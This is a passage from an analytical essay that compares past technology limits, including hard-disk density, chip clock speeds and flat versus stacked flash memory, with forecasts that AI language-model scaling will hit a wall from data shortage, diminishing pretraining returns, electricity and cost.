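Disks show why this depends on the pace of progress. In the early 2000s density was growing by about 55% a year. Adding a fifth disk to a four-disk drive added only as much capacity as about six months of that growth, so disk makers still had to solve the density problem. Between 2009 and 2018 density grew by 7.6% a year, and going from five disks to eleven added as much capacity as almost 11 years of growth at that rate. Disk makers could therefore keep selling bigger drives for a long time without heat-assisted recording.

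Causation may run the other way, though. Chipmakers turned to multiple cores because clock speed had stalled, so the alternative was partly a result of the wall. This objection is weaker for fibre, since operators could always have used a second fibre.

Two of the six questions therefore account for most of the difference: how much room there is to change the other terms, and whether buyers can easily get the same thing another way. Lithography in 1977 and disks in 1997 had plenty of room and no easy alternative, and engineers passed both limits without slowing down. Fibre, clock speed and single exposures had little room and an easy alternative, and the limit stayed while something else improved. The write field had both room and an alternative, and disk makers passed that limit slowly. The gate insulator is an intermediate case, because strained silicon could substitute for a thinner insulator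 for only two generations. Airliners had no room at an affordable price, and there was no other way to get passengers to their destinations faster, so airliner speeds stopped rising.

### A test on flash memory

Flash memory keeps data without power in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives. In the classic design, each cell is a transistor with an extra conductor, the floating gate, sealed in insulator between the gate and the channel. A high voltage makes electrons tunnel onto the floating gate, where they stay. Their charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the chip reads the data by measuring that voltage.

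Around 2010, people in the industry expected these cells to stop shrinking. Dean Klein of the memory maker Micron warned in a speech that fewer than 200 electrons made the difference between a 0 and a 1 (Cadence, 2010). A cell that stores three bits has to distinguish eight levels of charge, so 200 electrons would leave about 29 between one level and the next. Parat (2013), in a talk for Intel, said that shrinking also makes neighbouring cells disturb each other more, increases the effect of a single electron, and raises the noise in the channel.

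The most detailed forecast was *The Bleak Future of NAND Flash Memory* (2012), by Grupp, Davis and Swanson. They tested 45 chips from six manufacturers, with features from 72 down to 25 nanometres, by writing and erasing blocks of cells until each chip reached its rated lifetime. Each extra bit per cell made writing about four times slower and cut the number of times a cell could be rewritten by a factor of 10 to 20. They fitted curves to the results and projected them down to 6.5 nanometres, the smallest size in the industry's roadmap. They concluded that the cost per bit of solid-state drives for general business use, which had been dropping by 40% to 50% a year, would stop falling. Flash prices had already flattened in 2011.

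Forecasters disagreed about how long flat cells would last. Yoon and Tressler (2012) told an industry conference that flat cells would last until 2012 or 2013 and that stacked cells would take over in 2014 or 2015. Choe, of the analysis firm TechInsights, recalled that some analysts had expected flat cells to end at around 20 nanometres, but he thought they would stay competitive at 14, 12 and even single-digit sizes. According to imec, a Belgian research centre, flat cells stopped shrinking at a half-pitch of about 15 nanometres because of interference and poor reliability. Yoon and Tressler made the most accurate forecast.

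The two questions give the right answer for flash memory. By Yoon and Tressler's figures, hard disks cost about a tenth as much per gigabyte in 2012, but phone makers could not use them, so many buyers had no easy alternative. Manufacturers could barely shrink flat cells any further and had little room to store more bits in each one, but all the cells sat in a single layer, and manufacturers could add more layers.

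Repeating the whole process for each layer would have added too much cost. Manufacturers instead make all the layers of cells together:

1. They deposit a stack of alternating conducting and insulating films.
2. They etch deep holes down through the whole stack.
3. They coat the walls of each hole with insulator, a layer that traps charge, and more insulator, then add a thin tube of silicon as the channel.
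4. Each place where a hole crosses a conducting film is now a cell.

*3D NAND Flash Based on Planar Cells* (2017), a review from the chipmaker Macronix, gives the width of a hole as about 120 nanometres. That is easy to print, but a square that wide takes up the area of about 16 flat cells with a half-pitch of 15 nanometres, if each flat cell measures two half-pitches on each side. A stack therefore needs more than 16 layers to be denser than a flat chip, and one of Samsung's first stacked chips had 32. The stacked cells are also bigger. According to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2020), each one holds more electrons, and cells on the same layer no longer interfere with each other. The physics behind Klein's warning still applies, but chips can now get denser without smaller cells.

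Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to reveal 500-plus-layer NAND with 1.5Tb per die in February* gives the density of Samsung's next chip, which stores three bits per cell, as 42 gigabits per square millimetre. Even with no space lost to other circuits, flat three-bit cells would need a half-pitch of about 4 nanometres to match that. At the roadmap's 6.5 nanometres, they would have reached only about 18 gigabits per square millimetre.

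Progress did slow, though. The density of Samsung's three-bit chips rose from 11.55 gigabits per square millimetre in a 2022 paper to 42 in the one due in February 2027, or about 30% a year. If the cost per unit of chip area stayed the same, the cost per bit would fall by 23% a year, about half the old rate. Flash had plenty of room and many of its buyers had no easy alternative, so the two questions correctly predicted that it would pass its wall, but they didn't predict the slowdown.

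Grupp and colleagues' forecast shows a more serious weakness in the measure. Their formula for capacity includes feature size and bits per cell but not the number of layers, so anyone using it to measure the remaining room would have found very little. They were right about flat cells, but Toshiba had shown a cheap way to stack cells five years earlier. The measure works only if the formula includes the term that later changes, and engineers often get past a limit by adding a term.

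Stacked flash now has its own predicted wall. *Vertical NAND in a Ferroelectric-driven Paradigm Shift* (2025) argues that manufacturers can't make the stack much taller, because the finished chip has to fit into its package. To add layers, they have to make each one thinner, and the high voltages needed for writing then break down the insulation. The paper proposes ferroelectric materials, which need less voltage, and a real wall would strengthen its case for them. SK Hynix's "400-layer" chip also suggests a limit. It has only 375 layers because taller stacks are hard to connect reliably, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix moves 375-layer NAND into mass production, replacing tungsten with molybdenum*. But Micron plans to go from 276 layers straight to more than 400, with output rising from the second half of 2027, 조 (2026) reported in *마이크론, 400단 직행…삼성 낸드 선점효과 시험대*. 조 could not confirm how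 many chips Samsung is making with its own design of more than 400 layers.

### Criteria chosen with hindsight

Anyone who picks explanations after seeing the results will find some that fit. Suppose each of the six tests were a coin toss. A single test would match all seven outcomes once in 128 tries, and the chance that at least one of the six would do so is about 5%. But several entries in the table could go either way. If two of the seven outcomes are flexible, the chance rises to 17%, and combining tests in pairs raises it further. Flash is only a partial check on this, because its outcome was also known in advance.

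People at the time would have filled in the table differently, because they judged the remaining room from recent practice. Lithographers in 1980 regarded optics as a mature science and would have entered little room for their own technology. The roadmap's planners in 2003 forecast clock speeds of 53 GHz for 2018 and would have entered plenty. Both would have been wrong. Optics textbooks already gave the greatest possible NA in air, and Dennard and two colleagues had explained in 1995 why the threshold voltage could not keep falling. A careful forecaster could have used the test, but few people did the calculation.

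### Forgotten plateaus

None of the seven technologies in the table stalled without a successor, which is a reason to suspect that the sample is skewed. All seven come from industries with huge markets and decades of published records. A technology that stalled early, in a small market, leaves few records and no famous forecast. For example, the process for making phthalic anhydride from naphthalene stalled, and hardly anyone outside the chemical industry has heard of it.

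Selective memory can greatly exaggerate how often predicted walls fall. If half of them fall, but people remember four in five of those that fall and one in five of those that hold, then 80% of the walls they remember will have fallen.

A similar bias affects single technologies, because people follow the measure that keeps improving. Flash chips got much denser, but buyers accepted cells that wear out after far fewer rewrites. If people had followed reliability instead, they would have seen flash get worse.

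### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change what happens. Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drive components, "Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve", compared manufacturers that used the same kinds of parts and found that progress on a component flattened at different levels in different companies. A physical limit cannot explain the difference, because it would be the same for every company. Some firms got far more out of an old component than others did, and the firms that switched early to its replacement gained no strategic advantage. According to Henderson, Christensen also found that individual components often improved dramatically and unexpectedly, and he thought the technology was too complex to forecast accurately.

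Fear of a limit can attract money as well as drive it away. Lu and Charap's 1994 simulations led to a 1995 workshop where engineers saw the promise of perpendicular recording, and the roadmap's red cells for memory chips gave researchers 12 years to find a new structure. In these cases, companies spent money on getting past the limit, whereas the companies Christensen studied spent it on a replacement for the part, and progress on the old part stopped.

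The table can't fully separate the two effects. Disk density might have stalled in the early 2000s if Lu and Charap had not published their simulations, and clock speeds might have risen a little further if chipmakers had put less effort into adding cores. Christensen could separate the effects only because several companies were working on the same component at the same time. Nobody can make that comparison for EUV, which only one company sells.

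## What do these cases say about an AI scaling wall?

Predictions that artificial intelligence will hit a wall usually concern language models, programs that learn to predict text. Developers have improved these models for years by making them larger, but each improvement of the same size takes several times as much computing as the one before. Forecasters have named four things that could end the trend: a shortage of human-written text, weaker gains from larger training runs, a lack of electricity and chips, and cost. The text shortage looks like a conditional limit, and electricity and cost look like economic ones. Nobody can yet classify the weaker gains, because no formula gives the best result a larger run could reach.

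### What a scaling law is

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. They measure its errors by the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

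In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, which the field calls compute:

loss = (C0 ÷ C)^α

C is the compute, and C0 and α are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. They found similar formulas for the amount of data and for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. For compute, α was only about 0.05, so each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which cuts the remaining loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

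Many researchers now add a constant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does in its definition:

loss = floor + A × C^−α

According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), the loss floor is usually interpreted as the unpredictability of text, since even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. The data provide very little evidence of where the floor lies. The table compares two invented curves, one with no floor and an α of 0.05, the other with a floor at half the starting loss and an α of 0.115.

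| Compute, relative to the start | Loss with no floor | Loss with a floor at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 trillion | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The curves stay within about 1% of each other over the first hundredfold increase, roughly the step from one generation of GPT models to the next. Someone fitting an S-curve to early data has the same difficulty.

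### Running out of text

The most explicit wall forecast comes from the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when developers would have used all the public text that people have written. The calculation, with figures updated to 2024, has four steps:

1. The part of the web that search engines index holds about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion.
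2. Much of that is junk. Developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without making the model noticeably worse.
3. Training on the same text several times helps, but less each time. It is worth at most three to five times as much text.
4. The effective stock is therefore about 400 trillion tokens (510 × 0.2 × 4 is 408). The largest training sets held about 10 trillion and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so a 40-fold gap closes in a little over four years.

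This gives a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. Like the forecasts for lithography, the date barely depends on the size of the limit. If the stock of text were ten times larger, developers would use it up only 2.6 years later. The date depends much more on the assumption that developers will keep needing 2.4 times as much text each year.

The prediction that AI will run out of training text rests on a count of web pages and the growth trend in training datasets, not on a law of physics. Villalobos and colleagues argue that public human-written text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade, but they also list ways around the problem: text written by AI systems, other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token. They estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its videos to about 1,350 trillion.

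Two years of evidence have been mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds no definitive evidence that AI-written text can replace human text in pretraining, although mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster. AI-written text has been more useful in the later stages of training. The report also cites an estimate that AI systems have produced more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, which makes human writing harder to collect.

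Better selection of text has helped a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer collections cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. So developers can get more from text than its amount suggests. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, and Villalobos and colleagues expect a run that exhausts the web to use about 5 × 10²⁸, so the result may not hold at that scale.

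### Weaker gains from larger runs

In November 2024 journalists reported diminishing returns at several AI companies, and Wikipedia's draft article *AI Scaling Wall* dates the phrase's popularity to those reports. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. The investor Marc Andreessen said models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", according to a commentary by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in Fortune (2025). That December Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because compute was growing but there was only one internet to train on.

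In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes the slowdown. OpenAI had increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. It increased pretraining another tenfold for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model.

For two years outsiders could only guess at the size of the effect. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of successive models on code that OpenAI kept out of training. The table also includes one result from Microsoft on the same test. The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token.

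| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. So the November 2024 reports described a real plateau at OpenAI, which ended with GPT-5.3.

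That reading needs some caution. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one put 5% more text into each token, each token would be about 5% harder to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would appear to have got worse, from 0.91 to about 0.96. That would hide more than half of a gain as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

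The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining never stalled and only became boring. He would still like to see the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. This omission is important because a scaling law relates loss to compute, and OpenAI has plotted loss against dates. The fall in 2026 might have taken 40 times the compute or hardly any more, with very different implications for the years ahead. OpenAI credits long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

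### Electricity, chips and money

Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts by the end of 2025, about as much as New York State at its peak. Leading chips do roughly ten times as much calculation per watt as those of a decade ago, an improvement of about 26% a year. If compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year while efficiency improves by 26%, electricity use will grow 2.6-fold a year and reach about 530 gigawatts after three years, more than the United States uses on average.

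Developers can't keep up that pace for long because power stations, grid connections, permits and factory space are limited, and one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Physics is not the obstacle, since the switches on a chip use more than 100,000 times the theoretical minimum energy. *The Year AI Went Industrial* summarises the *State of AI Report 2025* as saying that the barriers had moved from technique to capital, politics and physics. Politics has since become more of an obstacle. In November 2026 American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*.

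The same article covers the report of AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, wrote that there is not enough new, high-quality data for scaling and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. It added that "AI is not yet paying its way".

The finances support the panel on that last point. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, puts AI-related borrowing at more than $500 billion in 2026. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion this year but may spend $45 billion more than it takes in, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had forecast. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went to serving paying customers. The rest went to training, research and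 free users.

If Anthropic's computing bill rose 2.6-fold a year, in line with the electricity estimate, it would go from about $18 billion in 2026 to about $320 billion in 2029. Better methods would reduce that. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, so a developer could repeat last year's result with about half the compute. Developers have generally used the savings to build better models instead.

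### What developers did instead

Developers had a second way to improve models before most of the wall reports appeared. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they need more computing during use, known as inference. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

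Progress on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, sped up after the wall reports. According to Epoch's page "AI capabilities progress has sped up", the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, or about 9 points a year. It reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra gives 167 for September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

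A result from open models, which anyone can download and study, suggests how much of that came from outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models built on base models with the same pretraining loss. Newer ones still scored higher, and their index rose 52% as fast as that of the best open models (the plausible range is 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, progress would continue at about half speed even if pretraining stopped improving, but Ivanov is not sure that it does.

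### The newer routes cost more to use

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models and found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Such increases were feasible at first because OpenAI started with very little reinforcement learning, but Ord thinks they will soon be impractical. Further gains of this kind would then have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which makes each answer more expensive.

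The difference matters because a company pays for training once but pays for inference on every question. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training, the model answers 100 billion questions, and computing each answer costs 0.1 cents. Training adds 1 cent per answer, for a total of 1.1 cents. If the model does a hundred times as much reasoning, the total rises to 11 cents, and more customers will not bring down the 10 cents spent on computing. Network operators face the same problem when they light a second fibre.

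Ord wrote when pretraining appeared to have stalled, and OpenAI's curve suggests that it has since resumed. That weakens his conclusion about AI progress as a whole, but it doesn't affect his comparison of the two newer routes. Any company that relies on reasoning alone still faces the costs he describes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam presents evidence that AI is also improving more slowly in practice than on tests. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. One measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. At OpenAI, this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, but he is measuring what users care about.

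Developers have also tried running many copies of a model at once. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra copies solve a large number of problems faster but do little to help solve harder ones, and that the gains may even stop. He concedes that there is little experimental data. Chip designers ran into much the same limit with extra cores.

### The four claims against the six tests

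The table applies the questions that compared the earlier walls.

| Claimed wall | Hard or conditional | Room in other terms | Substitute in a laboratory | Buyers would pay | Coordinated research | Need met another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text runs out, about 2028 | Conditional | A few years' growth | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, better text and reinforcement learning |
| Larger pretraining runs gain less | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, already on sale | So far | No | Yes, more reasoning per answer |
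| Electricity and chips | Conditional | Large in physics, small by 2030 | No | Yes, but voters object | No | Partly, more efficient methods |
| Cost | Economic | Depends on revenue | Not applicable | Unclear | No | Partly, smaller models |

The text limit is the clearest case of a conditional limit. It assumes that developers train on public text written by people, use each text only a few times, and need ever more of it, and they are already changing all of these conditions. How much time this will add is less certain. Adding all the web's images and video to the indexed text would give about four times as much material, which would add only 1.6 years at the old growth rate. So developers can keep scaling past 2028 only if they find a way to need less data, and Patel and Han's results suggest they might.

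The limit on electricity is a conditional physical limit, but in practice it is economic. Developers can buy more power, as chipmakers could have bought liquid nitrogen, if customers will pay enough for the result. The limit on cost works like Rock's law for chip factories. A developer can afford a bill that grows 2.6-fold a year as long as revenue grows as fast, and bond investors have started to doubt that it will. Világgazdaság reports that the extra interest lenders want from Oracle rose by 1.78 percentage points in three months, and from the data centre company CoreWeave by 5.57 points.

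Nobody knows how much more larger pretraining runs can improve models, but buyers could easily get better results from reasoning models instead. Based on the earlier cases, we would therefore expect pretraining to stall while something else improved, which is roughly what happened from 2023 to 2025. But pretraining then started improving again, which chip clock speeds never did, and nobody outside the AI companies knows what it cost.

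The change also came much faster than in chips, where high-k insulators took about 12 years. AI developers were selling a new kind of model while the press was still reporting the problem. Changing a training method does not require a new factory. A real obstacle may therefore hold AI back for less time than the earlier cases suggest, at least where the solution is software.

None of the earlier industries had a reason to stop on purpose. According to Világgazdaság, Anthropic has delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, and both it and OpenAI have proposed slowing the most advanced development on safety grounds. Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to train models below certain levels of loss until they can monitor them better. If the curve flattens in 2027, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the companies reached a limit or slowed down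 as promised.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Rayleigh formula comes from the physics of waves, so an engineer can use it to calculate the limit of a lens that nobody has built. Scaling laws are curves that researchers fitted to past experiments, and they do not depend on language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports training small models on random walks through random networks, data that contain no power laws. A power law still fitted the loss better than an exponential curve did, with a squared error about 7 times smaller for loss against model size and 24 times smaller for loss against data size. The paper also says that one widely used form of the law "lacks theoretical support" and often fits worse than other methods.

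The fitted constants also change. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that scaling laws hold everything else fixed, including the model's design and the kind of text, and that the formula and its constants may depend on the model's type and size. Kaplan's team and a later one fitted different constants. A developer who changes the design or the data moves to another curve, so the old curve can't be a wall. The current curve isn't guaranteed to continue, either.

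A lithographer can always work out the remaining room from the floor on k1, but AI has no equivalent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who work on AI forecasting and call for limits on development, point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that OpenAI itself lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of its measure. They think limiting perplexity would help, but warn that developers could game the limit. For example, a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text terribly and so have high perplexity.

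Knowing the lowest possible loss would not establish a limit on ability, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning make models more capable without lowering the loss. It is also hard to predict from the loss which abilities will appear. Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that fluent conversation would arrive near 0.99 or new mathematics near 0.76, and he expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 without knowing what they will be. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that the test data come from OpenAI's own internal code, so few outsiders can check any of this.

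Benchmarks cause a different problem. Doubling a disk's areal density doubles the number of files it can store, but a point on the Capabilities Index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of ability. The index rose by about 17 points from GPT-4 to o1 and by about the same from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but nobody can say whether the models' abilities grew equally, because the scores depend on how Epoch combines the tests. A different choice of tests would give a different growth rate, and perhaps a plateau. Naam makes the related complaint that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

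This objection doesn't apply to claims about inputs. Tokens, gigawatts and dollars are as easy to count as bits per square inch, so the forecasts about text, electricity and cost can be checked on a given date. The claim that "AI is hitting a wall" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify a quantity.

### Two uses of chip history

Dylan Patel, Daniel Nishball and AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis expect AI to keep improving as chips did. In a passage quoted in *Engineering law*, a page of notes by jszhn, they argue that the chip industry kept moving quickly when one trend slowed because others, such as parallel hardware and better packaging, were ready to take over. They expect reasoning and inference to take over from pretraining in the same way.

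So far the prediction has been right, since the Capabilities Index rose faster after the pretraining plateau than before it. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because some of the replacements in the earlier cases, such as extra cores, disks and fibres, were worse than the trends they replaced. The history supports the claim that something will keep improving, but it does not show that the new trend will be as cheap as the old one, and Ord's figures suggest that in AI it is not.

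Others use the same history to argue for a plateau. Gary Marcus, who has criticised reliance on scaling since at least 2022, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying in late 2024 that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and comparing them to Moore's law, which held "for a long period of time". The comparison is a good one, but Moore's law continued for decades after engineers first expected it to end, so knowing that a trend is empirical doesn't help predict when it will stop. Marcus wrote that "pure scaling" of data and compute might be hitting a wall. OpenAI's chart suggests that he was right for a time about the company's pretraining, but not about its models' abilities.

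A more specific argument concerns the chips themselves. Better hardware has driven improvements in AI for years, but according to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, Moore's law has either already stalled or will soon reach fundamental limits, depending on the measure. This raises the question of what happens to AI when chips stop getting better.

Stanford HAI's figures suggest that slower chip improvement would make little difference at first, as long as investors keep paying for more data centres. Computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, of which chip efficiency contributed a factor of about 1.26 and new data centres a factor of 2.6. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. At 26% a year, a tenfold increase would take ten years instead of two, and by Kaplan's exponent that increase would lower the loss by 11%.
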